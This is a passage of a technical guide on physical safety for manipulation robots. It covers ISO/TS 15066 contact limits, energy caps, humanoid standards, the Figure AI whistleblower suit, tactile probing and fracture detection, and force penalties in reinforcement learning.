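Caps don't make a bad plan safe. A robot can pour bleach into a drinking glass without pressing on anything with more than 5 N. It can also comply with every force limit and still cut someone with a knife. In a talk reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether it is acceptable for a weak, force-limited robot to handle a knife.

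A robot can injure someone while carrying out a harmless plan. For example, an arm handing a patient a cup of tea may hit her wrist on the way. Semantic safety means choosing actions whose meaning and consequences are acceptable, and physical contact safety means keeping force, pressure and energy within limits while carrying them out. Testing whether a robot refuses dangerous instructions measures only semantic safety.

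Language models can help choose a plan, but Zhang and colleagues report that the models still make mistakes when they translate a task into forces, regions and tolerances. The researchers suggest turning an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a formal constraint for a safety filter to enforce. The number still has to be right, so if a language model supplies it, the builder should let the model tighten a measured cap but never loosen it.

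### How pain thresholds became limits

The most developed contact limits are those for people. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard that must not go beyond the onset of pain, and allows no injuries, even slight ones.

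Some of its limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, who pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. Standards writers then selected pressure values from the results, according to *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), published by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

The study used slow, sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much pressure, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that the specification does not allow impacts to the head or neck.

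The specification turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating each body region as a mass on a spring. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses the same body model, with a maximum force, a stiffness and an effective mass for each region. The table gives the specification's values for four regions, with stiffnesses as listed in InMotion's *Cobot Safety*. The speeds are calculated from the impact formula for a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg. Speeds for a "trapped" body part, which can't move away, use the limit for sustained force, and speeds for a free body part use twice that limit.

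| Body region | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed if trapped | Top speed if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 0.23 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 40,000 N/m | 2 kg | 0.36 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 50,000 N/m | 75 kg | 0.44 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60,000 N/m | 75 kg | 0.24 m/s | 0.49 m/s |

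The leg values use the whole body's mass because a standing person can't pull a leg back quickly. If a hand is trapped, the permitted speed falls to a sixth. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate impact model for trapped body parts, and they recommend calculating one. An arm under a blanket may be lying on a firm surface, so a robot in a bedroom should use the lower speed.

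These speeds apply only to blunt contact. The specification also limits pressure (force divided by area), and a gripper's edge or a held fork concentrates force on a small patch of skin. A builder therefore has to check the limits with each tool and object the robot may hold.

The force limit for a forearm is over 30 times the 5 N limit for the kitchen with thin cups, so a robot that stays within the limits for people can still break a lot of crockery. But a cap low enough for thin cups keeps a blunt push far below an adult's pain threshold. A robot that can't tell whether it has touched a cup or an arm can therefore safely apply the limit for cups to both.

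### Energy caps

A builder can also limit the hand's kinetic energy, but the resulting force depends on stiffness. If a contact of stiffness k absorbs energy E, the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{2kE}$$

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned policy with an energy cap for taking small objects from a person's palm. The program smooths the policy's velocity command to remove jitter, then scales it down if the kinetic energy, ½mv², would exceed 0.30 J. With the 0.93 kg mass used in the calculation, the cap allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. In 360 handovers with 12 volunteers, the contact force stayed below 10 N, and in 95% of them it stayed below 7 N.

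The whole system was gentle in the trials, but the 0.30 J cap doesn't guarantee the 50 N limit that Mulkana and colleagues set. If a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m were trapped against a table, 0.30 J would produce 212 N. Keeping the force within 50 N would require a cap of 0.017 J, or 0.19 m/s for the same mass. The low forces in the trials must have come largely from the policy's slow approach and from hands that could give way.

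The cap may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. In separate trials, half of the robot's reaches ended more than 1 cm from the target, which Mulkana and colleagues attribute partly to the filter suppressing small corrections near it. Some volunteers moved their hands slightly to help complete the handover.

Energy per area is a more useful measure for skin. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* proposes a limit of 0.18 J per square centimetre for its mildest class of impacts, or 0.14 J on the smallest area it considers, 0.8 cm². Energy tanks keep the arm stable but do not replace such a cap.

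### Whom the limits leave out

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. The study included no children or frail people, whose bones may break or skin tear under a force that a healthy adult would barely notice. It also couldn't cover people who can't feel or report pain, such as those with nerve damage or advanced dementia.

The limits assume that pain begins well before injury, so a robot that causes no pain causes no harm. This is sensible for a factory worker but may fail for an elderly person with brittle bones. Multiplying the adult limit by some fraction would be a guess. Until better data exist, builders of care robots have good reason to cap unintended contact at a few newtons and to ask clinicians about tasks that need more force, such as helping someone stand up.

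Even for adults, the evidence is uneven. Fraunhofer IFF distinguishes between the specification's values that were verified in volunteer studies and unverified ones taken from the literature. A later DGUV report describes the existing limits as based on a literature survey and never verified on human subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the Mainz study, although it may be accurate for values from other sources. The report presents new limits for all 29 body parts, calculated from impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people.

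ISO included the contact limits in its 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the tables are now in an annex that gives guidance rather than requirements. The revision also treats safety for collaboration as a property of a particular application, including its tools, objects and surroundings, and no longer of the robot alone. This answers Nelson Shea's question about the knife.

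ISO 10218 covers only industrial settings. Hartmann and colleagues list consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that interact with the public among its exclusions. Home robots come under ISO 13482, a 12-year-old standard for personal care robots. The proposed update to that standard covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A builder who follows the home standard may therefore still have to choose the contact limits.

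### Standards for humanoid robots

A fixed robot arm can usually respond to a fault by cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over when it loses power. Its whole body can then hit someone, even if the force at its hands is capped. In a report on humanoids, IEEE (2025) found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed or stable without active control.

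ISO is drafting a standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in 2028, and the text was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO limits the standard's scope to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid that clears the table in someone's home.

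China is adding standards faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the country's industry ministry proposed in August 2026 to create those standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety governance. By October the market regulator had approved six national standards, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). One sets requirements for how humanoids perceive their surroundings. Better perception may prevent some collisions, but it doesn't limit the force of those that still happen.

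### The lawsuit over Figure's robots

How hard a humanoid can hit is also at issue in a lawsuit. On November 21, 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he says that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

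Gruendel says he warned that Figure's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors (Particle.news, *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*).

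Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It said his allegations were false and that it would discredit them in court. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations.

A robot strong enough to carry heavy loads may well be able to fracture a skull, as many industrial arms can. The important safety question is whether a cap prevents such a blow when the policy or a sensor fails. Figure could answer much of that question by publishing force measurements from impact tests that deliberately introduce those faults.

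## Probing an object and detecting slip, yielding and cracks

A robot whose force, speed and energy are capped can risk touching an object lightly before deciding how to grip it. A probe is a small contact like this, made to learn about the object rather than to complete the task. It can show how stiff, heavy and slippery a cup is. The cup's strength is much harder to measure, because the direct way is to press until the cup breaks.

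### What a touch can measure

| Property | How the robot measures it | What it helps to set |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | Squeezes lightly and divides the added force by the added deformation | How slowly the fingers should close |
| Mass | Lifts the object and compares the joint torques with those of an empty hand | The least force that prevents slip |
| Friction | Loosens the grip until the object slips | The least force that prevents slip |
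| Sound | Taps the object, or listens while squeezing | A lower force limit, if the sound points to a crack |
| Strength | Squeezes until the object yields or breaks | The force limit, but too late for a brittle object |

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, measure mass and stiffness using only the sensors already built into an arm and gripper. For mass, the robot makes the same 15 cm lift with an empty gripper and again with the object. The difference in joint torques, Δτ, comes from the object's weight, so the mass is

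$$m = \frac{J_z \cdot \Delta\tau}{g\,|J_z|^2}$$

where J_z lists how fast each joint's rotation raises the hand. The estimates followed the true masses of five objects weighing from 13 to 963 g. For stiffness, the gripper closes until it meets resistance, opens slightly to check that the force falls, and then closes to a set force while recording force and position. The slope of that record distinguished a ripe avocado from two unripe ones.

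A robot has to let an object slip to measure its friction. *TacDexGrasp* (2026) did this with 12 objects by gripping each one, opening the fingers gradually and recording the force at which it slipped. The coefficients of friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.2. The measurement is useful because the 300 g cup from the earlier examples needs 3.7 N per finger at a coefficient of 0.4, but only 1.2 N at 1.2.

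Beveridge and Nayar avoid a separate probing stage because it takes too long when speed matters. Their robot instead revises its estimates and its grip 250 times a second during the grasp. Different combinations of properties can produce the same touch signals, so the method needs a prior for the object's class.

Pavlic and colleagues use fingertip sensors to measure the sideways load directly, without estimating mass or friction. The controller tightens the grip as that load grows, ideally before anything moves. With their settings, the commanded grip force rises by about 6 N for each newton of sideways load on a finger, though the actual force is lower, especially on soft objects. The gripper held a steel cup steady while someone poured water into it, but when someone dropped weights into a coffee container, the container slipped visibly before the grip caught it. The controller's upper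 limit of 40 N is meant to protect the sensors and motors rather than the object.

### Why stiffness is a poor guide to strength

Among objects of the same kind, stiffness can help a robot estimate how much force is safe. A soft avocado probably bruises more easily than a hard one, and the robot's builder could measure how the force that causes bruising varies with stiffness. Stiffness is not a useful guide across different kinds of object, because some, like the eggshell in the first section, are stiff but weak.

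It also fails for a cracked cup. According to Stable Micro Systems' *How to Measure Fracturability and Brittleness*, larger defects make a material fracture at lower stress. These defects hardly change how the material responds before it fractures. As a rough guide, a 5 mm crack at the side of an 80 mm square ceramic plate lowers its stiffness by about 1.5% when the plate is pulled at two opposite edges. In the first section's example, a crack of that length lowered the cup's strength from 60 to 6 N.

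The finger pads mask even this small change. If the wall has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and the pad 10,000 N/m, most of the deformation occurs in the pad, and the crack changes the combined stiffness by about 0.1%, which is too little for any gripper described here to detect.

Sound is more promising, because a crack can change how an object vibrates. *Robotic Inspection and Characterization of Subsurface Defects on Concrete Structures* (Hoxha, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that taps concrete and maps hidden defects from the sound. In tests on slabs, the robot revealed shallow defects. People check crockery in much the same way, since an intact cup usually rings when tapped and a cracked one often gives a dull note. But the results from concrete may not apply to teacups, so a builder would first have to record taps on many intact and cracked cups to find out how often the test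 is right.

### Updating the prior after a harmless squeeze

A squeeze that does no damage is some evidence that the object is strong. In the running example, 5% of the cups are thin, with the Weibull distribution of strengths given earlier, and the rest never break. Let p be the share of thin cups and s(F) the probability that a thin cup survives a force F. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving cup is thin is

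$$P(\text{thin}\mid\text{survived } F) = \frac{p\,s(F)}{1-p+p\,s(F)}, \qquad s(F)=e^{-(F/12)^5}$$

| Force of the squeeze | Thin cups that break | Chance that a surviving cup is thin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| 5 N | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 N | 33% | 3.4% |
| 12 N | 63% | 1.9% |
| 15 N | 95% | 0.25% |

The robot learns little when a cup survives a squeeze, unless that squeeze would have broken many of the thin cups. For example, a thin cup has a 33% chance of breaking at 10 N, and still has a 32% chance after surviving 5 N.

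If the cup survives 10 N, the probability that it is thin falls to 3.4%, and the robot should keep holding it at 10 N. The cup has already withstood that force, so the only remaining risk is a slip, with an expected loss of 3.0. Going to 20 N would raise the expected loss to 3.9, of which 3.4 comes from thin cups that survived the first squeeze and would break at the second. In the earlier example, where a drop was as bad as a break, 20 N became the better limit once the thin share fell below 3.7%. That threshold doesn't apply here because it included the risk of the cup breaking at 10 N.

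The calculation assumes that the first squeeze did no lasting harm, but cracks in materials such as glass can grow slowly under a steady load. The squeeze also tested only the patch of wall that the fingers pressed, so it is poor evidence that the cup will survive if the robot turns it and grips it across a crack.

A robot therefore learns nothing more about an object's strength by repeating a harmless squeeze at the same force, and each repeat adds risk if damage is building up. Repeating the squeeze can still reduce measurement noise. Lin and colleagues measure each object's stiffness five times and take the most common result, which is reasonable for a hard avocado but less so for a ripe one that may bruise.

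### Han's probing procedure

Han built a gripper that tries to find both edges of the safe force window by touch alone, with no camera and no prior knowledge of the object. Each finger carries one pressure sensor costing less than $5 under a rubber pad. The procedure has five steps:

1. The fingers close at a steady speed until both sensors read at least 1.25 N. The robot records the object's width.
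2. The gripper squeezes about five times, using multiples of the contact force, and lets go if the object deforms too far. The average ratio of added force to added displacement gives the stiffness κ.
3. The robot calculates a grip force from the stiffness and lifts the object.
4. With the object in the air, the robot lowers its target force by 2% at a time. If the measured force falls below 75% of the target, it records a slip and tightens the grip at once. The average over three slips becomes the lower bound.
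5. The robot raises the target by 2% at a time towards a provisional ceiling. If the measured force falls 20 to 25% short of the target, it treats the object as yielding and records that force as the ceiling. Otherwise the provisional ceiling stands.

The provisional force ceiling is the smallest of three values: the stiffness times an allowed deformation, a fixed multiple of the lower bound, and the gripper's maximum force.

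The grip force for the lift rises in a straight line with stiffness:

$$F = F_c + \frac{\kappa-\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa_{\max}-\kappa_{\min}}\,(F_m-F_c)$$

F_c is the force at contact and F_m is 5 N. The stiffness range is 200 to 4000 N/m. When F_c is 1.25 N, the formula gives 1.6 N for Han's foam block and 2.5 N for the stiffer tortilla chips.

| Object | Mass | Measured stiffness | Lower bound | Ceiling |
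|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofu | 38.7 g | 20 N/m | 0.5 N | 1.3 N |
| Marshmallow | 2.2 g | 89 N/m | 0.7 N | 1.5 N |
| Foam block | 5.7 g | 574 N/m | 0.9 N | 3.3 N |
| Business card | 1.2 g | 886 N/m | 0.8 N | 2.6 N |
| Dry maple seed | 0.2 g | 1112 N/m | 0.9 N | 3.6 N |
| Chips | 1.5 g | 1487 N/m | 1.0 N | 3.8 N |
| Quarter-dollar coin | 5.6 g | 2343 N/m | 1.2 N | 4.6 N |
| Rock | 69.2 g | 2515 N/m | 1.1 N | 4.3 N |
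| Aluminium block | 101.3 g | 3113 N/m | 1.8 N | 7.1 N |

The fifth step works well on objects that yield gradually. The tofu had a provisional ceiling of 2 N, a force that destroyed it in trials without the check. With the check, the force reading stopped rising while the fingers kept closing, so the robot lowered the ceiling to 1.3 N, and the tofu survived with a small dent. The business card had a provisional ceiling of 8 N because it was fairly stiff, but it began to yield at 2.6 N. It ended up slightly bent, while a card gripped without the check stayed folded.

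Even so, the sensor is barely sensitive enough for such objects. Its contact threshold of 1.25 N is almost as high as the tofu's force limit. By the time the gripper detected contact with the marshmallow, it had already squeezed the marshmallow from 17.6 to 11.9 mm.

The lower bounds are also too high for light objects. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, holding 1.5 g of chips takes about 0.02 N per finger, a fiftieth of the 1.0 N that the robot recorded. Han acknowledges that the lower bound depends on the chosen thresholds and may not be close to the true value. Overestimating it is a problem for fragile objects because it rules out gentler forces that would still hold them.

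### What the stiffness rule does to brittle objects

The rule allows more force on stiffer objects, so it set a higher ceiling for the chips (3.8 N) than for the foam (3.3 N). This order is wrong, because foam recovers from a firm squeeze that would break a chip. Han did not squeeze either object until it failed, so the safety margins are unknown. The ceilings can't be estimates of strength, since the rock's is only 0.5 N above the chips'.

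A ceramic cup would measure near the top of the stiffness range whether or not it was cracked, so a robot following the rule would grip it at close to 5 N to lift it. That force is acceptable for the cup with the 5 mm crack, which slips below 3.7 N and breaks at about 6 N. A cup with a 20 mm crack would break at 3 N, before the robot had finished tightening its grip.

Raising the force to find a ceiling is riskier. Han's copper and aluminium blocks received ceilings of 6.8 to 7.6 N, and a cup that measured as stiff might receive a similar one. A check up to 7 N would break the cup with the 5 mm crack and about 6.5% of the thin cups, five times as many as a 5 N grip breaks. The check treats a falling reading as a warning, but a brittle object's reading may not fall until the object has cracked. However, in Han's test of a hard, brittle maple seed, the check lowered the ceiling from 8 to about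 4 N, and the robot went on to carry the seed. This was only one seed, and the soft finger pads may have caused some of the drop in the reading.

If an object might be brittle, the builder should leave out the fifth step. A grip that already holds the cup needs no more force, so the robot has little reason to find out how much more the cup could take. The fourth step is useful, but the robot should do it a few millimetres above the table, where a slip does little harm.

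A builder also has to decide whether the time this takes is acceptable. In Han's tests, the robot spent around 40 seconds finding the bounds, then 25 seconds varying its squeeze to learn how the object responds. The resulting model reduced the largest force error on the aluminium block from 1 N to less than 0.5 N, which matters when the window is as narrow as the tofu's 0.8 N. The model also let the robot allow for its own uncertainty, and the robot kept hold of the block when someone struck it with a rod, whereas it dropped the block when it used a constant lower limit.

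### Listening for slip and fracture

A robot usually has some time to react to slip, because the object has to slide before it falls, but it has less time to react to a crack. Wang and colleagues' SAFE system listens for both.

Two plastic films on one flexible finger turn vibrations into electrical signals. The films and their electronics cost about $84, compared with $355 or more for the camera-based touch sensors that Wang and colleagues list. About 100 times a second, a classifier uses the last half-second of these signals, along with the gripper motor's current and position, to label the contact as normal, slip or fracture.

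To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues slowly crushed eggshells and potato chips and let bottles and cups slip. They used high-speed video to label 191 fracture events. On grasps left out of training, the classifier recognised 90% of the half-second fracture recordings and 91% of the slips. It mistook one for the other in only 3 of 437 cases. Without the sound, it detected fractures much less accurately.

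The false alarms are a bigger problem. The classifier labelled 5.7% of normal recordings as fractures. If the robot breaks 0.5% of the cups it handles and the classifier labels one recording per grasp, only about 7% of its fracture alarms would be real. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop and inspect the cup, but not to throw it away.

The classifier guides the controller described in the section on force limits, which grips again with 1.2 times the current after each failed test lift. If the robot detects a fracture while closing again, it ends the attempt. The success rate was 91.3% on the kinds of object used in training and 82.4% in 51 grasps of objects not used in training (onion-ring snacks, a soap-coated glass beaker and a plastic cup). Success fell as the objects got heavier. The robot lifted the beaker in all seven trials at 51 g but in only seven of eleven at 167 g.

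It isn't clear how much the fracture detection contributed. The fixed low force in the earlier comparison also held all ten eggshells and seven of the eight chips, as SAFE did, so the gentle start was enough for the fragile objects. SAFE's gains over the low force came from heavier objects, where the robot tightened its grip in response to slips. A fairer test of fracture detection would use objects that are both heavy and weak, so that the robot has to grip them with close to the force that would break them.

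The step of 1.2 is a good choice for the cracked cup. The cup's window runs from 3.7 to 6 N, a ratio of 1.6, so a robot that increases its force by a fifth each time can't skip over it. Starting at 2 N, the robot would reach 4.1 N after four increases. A robot that doubled its force each time might go from 3.6 to 7.2 N and break the cup. Even a step of 1.2 is too large for the coffee-filled paper cup, which slipped below 2.9 N and typically dented at 3.2 N. In general, the step has to be smaller than the ratio between the window's two edges, and the robot doesn't know either edge exactly.

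Wang and colleagues state that a robot can detect a fracture only after a crack has formed. It can then stop squeezing before the crack spreads, which may save part of an eggshell because eggshells crack progressively. Stopping would be too late for a chip, which breaks at once, and might be too late for a glass.

### Predicting a break before it happens

To prevent the first crack, a robot would have to recognise when an object is about to crack. In *Learning by Breaking*, Ishikawa, Hamaya and colleagues (2022) trained a system to do this for food, using touch readings from a robot as it broke the food. They wanted the robot to handle ingredients without irreversible failures.

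Breaking food for every new task is wasteful, so in a follow-up, Omron (2023) reports training a model on toy blocks, ping-pong balls and jellies instead. The researchers chose these reusable objects to cover three common kinds of failure: cracking, rupturing and crushing. They combined the recordings with domain generalisation, which trains a model to rely on features that different objects share. They tested the model with tofu, bananas, potato chips and tomatoes, and found the combination effective for picking up food.

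This is encouraging for a builder who can't break hundreds of wine glasses, but it is far from showing that the model would work on glass. A substitute is useful only if it gives the same warning signs as the real object, and jelly, unlike glass, deforms a great deal before it fails. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which materials gave off high-frequency sound before they yielded, so brittle objects may give some warning too. They suggest predicting fractures as future work but have not tried it with SAFE.

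Any warning has to come early enough for the robot to act on it. If the cracked cup starts to make a faint noise at 95% of its 6 N limit and the grip force is rising by 20 N per second, the robot has 15 milliseconds to stop. At 1 N per second, it has 300 milliseconds. The robot therefore has to squeeze slowly near the force limit to make use of a warning. SAFE's half-second recordings would be too long for a sign this brief unless the noise stood out strongly.

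### When force readings are not enough

Force sensors can miss breakage in soft food. In *Learning Bimanual Scooping Policies for Food Acquisition* (2022), Grannen, Wu and colleagues built a robot that pushes food into a spoon with a second tool. They mounted a force sensor on the pusher and ran three trials each with grapes, strawberries and tofu, but the readings didn't distinguish the fragile tofu from the more robust fruit. In two more recordings, one piece of tofu broke and the other didn't, and the researchers couldn't tell from the forces which one had broken. They suspect that the pusher scraping along the plate masked the signal.

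Grannen and colleagues used cameras to keep a robot from breaking fragile food while pushing it onto a spoon. One classifier labels the food as fragile or robust from a picture. If the food is fragile, a second classifier uses images of the spoon to detect when the food is about to break, and the robot then stops pushing. They trained the second classifier on 30 recordings of tofu, and it also worked on jelly and cheesecake.

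| Fragile food | Weight lost, pusher travels the full distance | Weight lost, pusher stops 1 cm early | Weight lost, camera decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tofu | 2.5% | 41.1% | 0.4% |
| Red jelly | 1.1% | 21.4% | 0.4% |
| Cheesecake | 10.9% | 25.9% | 6.6% |
| Orange jelly | 9.7% | 62.3% | 0.4% |

Averaged over the four foods, the camera reduced the loss from 6.0% to 2.0% compared with pushing the full distance. (Grannen and colleagues state a reduction of 16.2%, which is the sum of the four differences.) Using a fixed safety margin, by stopping early every time, was much worse because some of the food never got into the spoon. The figures are rough, with only five trials per food, but this disadvantage is clear.

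Touch may still be useful for judging fragility despite this result, because the sensor measured the forces on a tool that was also rubbing against a plate. Wang and colleagues placed theirs on the finger that held the object. A builder should put the sensor close to the contact and probe while nothing else is touching the hand. The camera method will be hard to apply to crockery, because a cup doesn't visibly bulge before it breaks, as tofu does.

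### When to stop probing

A probe is worth making if it is likely to change what the robot does next, and if that change saves more than the probe costs. Let J_now be the lowest expected cost without the probe and J_after the lowest expected cost once the result is known. The robot should probe only if

$$J_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{after}}] > c$$

where c covers the time taken and the chance that the probe itself does damage.

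When dropping the cup is as bad as breaking it, a 5 N squeeze gains nothing, because it leaves the thin share at 4.9% and the best force at 10 N. Suppose instead that a tap test flags 80% of the thin cups and 5% of the sound ones. If the tap raises no flag, the thin share falls to 1.1% and the best force rises to 20 N. Averaged over both results, the tap lowers the expected loss from about 4.7 to 3.0, on a scale where a harmless slip close to the table counts as 1. The tap is worth making if it adds a loss of less than about 1.6. The accuracy figures are invented to illustrate why a gentle test that can detect weakness is better than a firmer squeeze.

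Lin and colleagues apply a similar idea without calculating probabilities. A language model decides whether the robot needs another measurement, and a second model ranks the objects worth measuring. To find the one empty can among two sealed and two open ones, the robot weighed only the open ones. That took 257 seconds on average, compared with 397 for weighing all four. To choose the ripe avocado, it skipped the green ones and took 300 seconds on average instead of 516. Each average covers only the successful trials out of ten, and none of the tasks involved an object that probing could easily break.

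For a fragile object, the robot should stop probing as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- A test lift a few millimetres above the table succeeds, with enough margin for the movement to come.
- The next squeeze would exceed the force limit.
- No likely result of the next probe would change the grip.
- The robot detects yielding, a crack or any response it can't explain.

If the object still slips at the force limit, more probing won't help, and the robot needs another way to hold it, such as support from below.

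A robot should never search for the yield point of something that might be a person. Pressing on a person's arm under a blanket can cause pain long before the force reading drops, so Han's ceiling check would give no warning. The robot should back away at the first unexpected contact and use other means to find out what it touched.

### After damage

If the sensors indicate a crack while the cup is still on the table, the robot should stop tightening its grip, open its fingers slowly and move away. It can then inspect the cup with a camera. The camera may miss a crack on the inside, so the robot should treat the cup as weak until a person has checked it.

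If the cup is already in the air, letting go would damage it further. SAFE reduces the motor current slightly when it detects a fracture after lifting, but there may be little room to loosen the grip. If the last grip slipped and the present one is 1.2 times as strong, loosening it by a sixth returns it to the force that already failed. It is safer to keep the grip steady, bring a tray or a second hand underneath if one is free, and lower the cup to the nearest surface.

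The rest of the task may have to change too. As Wang and colleagues point out, a robot that doesn't detect a fracture will continue with its original plan. A robot that has cracked a glass should not fill it and hand it to someone. It should keep people away from any fragments and report what happened, even when it can't confirm anything broke.

The builder should also have the robot record the force, where the fingers pressed and the type of object. If the object breaks, the force measures its strength in that grip. If it is undamaged, the force is a lower bound on that strength. If the robot records only whether it delivered the cup, the builder can't use either result to improve the next estimate of how many cups are weak.

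## Training objectives that penalise force and irreversible damage

A policy rewarded only for delivering a cup gains nothing by handling it gently. The builder can change this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but must choose what the penalty measures.

Researchers use "impact" in two senses. In robotics it usually means a physical blow. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) measures it as the rise in force from one time step to the next. In AI safety it means a lasting change an agent makes to its surroundings. Either can occur without the other, since a robot can strike a rubber mat without changing it permanently, or break a cracked cup by squeezing it slowly.

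### Prices and budgets for force

The simplest objective subtracts a multiple of the force F at every time step t:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - wF_t$$

The weight w sets how much task reward the robot loses for each newton of force. The penalty also applies to force the task requires. Holding the 300 g cup takes about 3.7 N, so at 20 time steps a second, a five-second carry adds up to 370 N of penalised force even if the robot makes no mistake. Carrying the cup twice as fast halves that sum, so the penalty encourages faster movement, which makes hard contact more likely.

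Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, charge only for force above a threshold:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \beta\max(0,\,F_t-F_{\text{th}})$$

Gentle holding is then free, however long it lasts.

A constrained objective replaces the fixed price with a budget. If c_t is the cost at step t and d is the total the builder allows, the policy π should solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

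Training usually turns the budget back into a penalty whose price λ can change. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]-d\Big)$$

The policy learns to maximise L at the current value of λ. The training program raises λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under. Suppose each break costs 1, the builder allows one break in 1,000 grasps, each delivery earns 1, and λ settles at 500. The builder has then in effect valued a cup at 500 deliveries. Under the expected-cost rule from the section on force limits, the builder chooses the penalty for a break and accepts the resulting break rate. This method instead lets the builder choose the break rate, then use the penalty that results from training to check whether that rate was sensible.

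Huang and colleagues object that setting a budget for total force requires knowing in advance how much force the task needs. They also reject a fixed limit on motor torque, because it must be high enough for the part of the task that needs the most force, and so allows that much force throughout. Both objections are fair, but neither applies to a budget for breaks.

Each additional limit needs its own multiplier. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MDPO* that these multipliers add settings to tune and can make training unstable or the policy too cautious. Their method first improves the policy for the task alone, then corrects it towards meeting the limits while changing it as little as possible. It still needs an adaptive weight for each limit.

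A learned limit doesn't replace a force cap, because the policy can exceed the limit throughout training and may still do so afterwards. For example, He and Deng don't guarantee that their trained policy will stay within its force limit.

### Why average force misleads

A penalty on average force can favour a grip that breaks an object over one that doesn't. If an object breaks at 10 N, a grip that applies a steady 3 N is safe. A grip that applies 2 N but spikes to 30 N in 1% of time steps breaks the object, yet its average force is lower, at 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 30 = 2.28 N.

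The table compares these grips, and a steady 6 N, over 100 time steps.

| Grip | Total force | Total force above 5 N | Peak force | Object with 10 N strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3 N | 300 N | 0 N | 3 N | Survives |
| 2 N with one spike of 30 N | 228 N | 25 N | 30 N | Breaks |
| Steady 6 N | 600 N | 100 N | 6 N | Survives |

The threshold penalty is correctly lower for the 3 N grip than for the spike, but it is four times higher for the steady 6 N grip than for the spike. Only a penalty on peak force is highest for the spike, which is the grip that breaks the object.

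Reinforcement learning works with sums over time, and a peak isn't a sum. Zhou and colleagues get round this by keeping a running maximum M_t of the cost so far, starting at zero, and charging only for increases:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t$$

If the force at successive steps is 2, 4, 3, 30 and 2 N, the penalties are 2, 2, 0, 26 and 0, which sum to the peak of 30. The policy needs M_t, the highest force so far, as an input because the penalty for the next squeeze depends on it.

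However, their constraint limits the average of this sum across attempts, so a policy can still satisfy it despite occasional high forces. A policy whose force peaks at 2 N in 99 grasps and 30 N in the hundredth has an average peak of 2.28 N, so it meets a 5 N limit while breaking one object in a hundred.

The builder can avoid this by penalising the chance of damage instead of the force. With P(S < F) as the probability that the object's strength S is below F, and C_b as the penalty for a break, the charge at each step is

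$$C_b\,\big[P(S<M_{t+1})-P(S<M_t)\big]$$

where M is now the highest force so far. Without discounting, the charges add up to C_b times the chance that the peak force breaks the object, which is the breakage term of the expected-cost rule. In the running example, where 5% of cups are thin and a break costs 100, raising the peak from 5 to 10 N costs 1.6. Squeezing again at 10 N costs nothing, which is right only if repeated squeezes do no cumulative harm. Discounting would make late spikes cheaper than early ones, so the builder should leave it out of this term.

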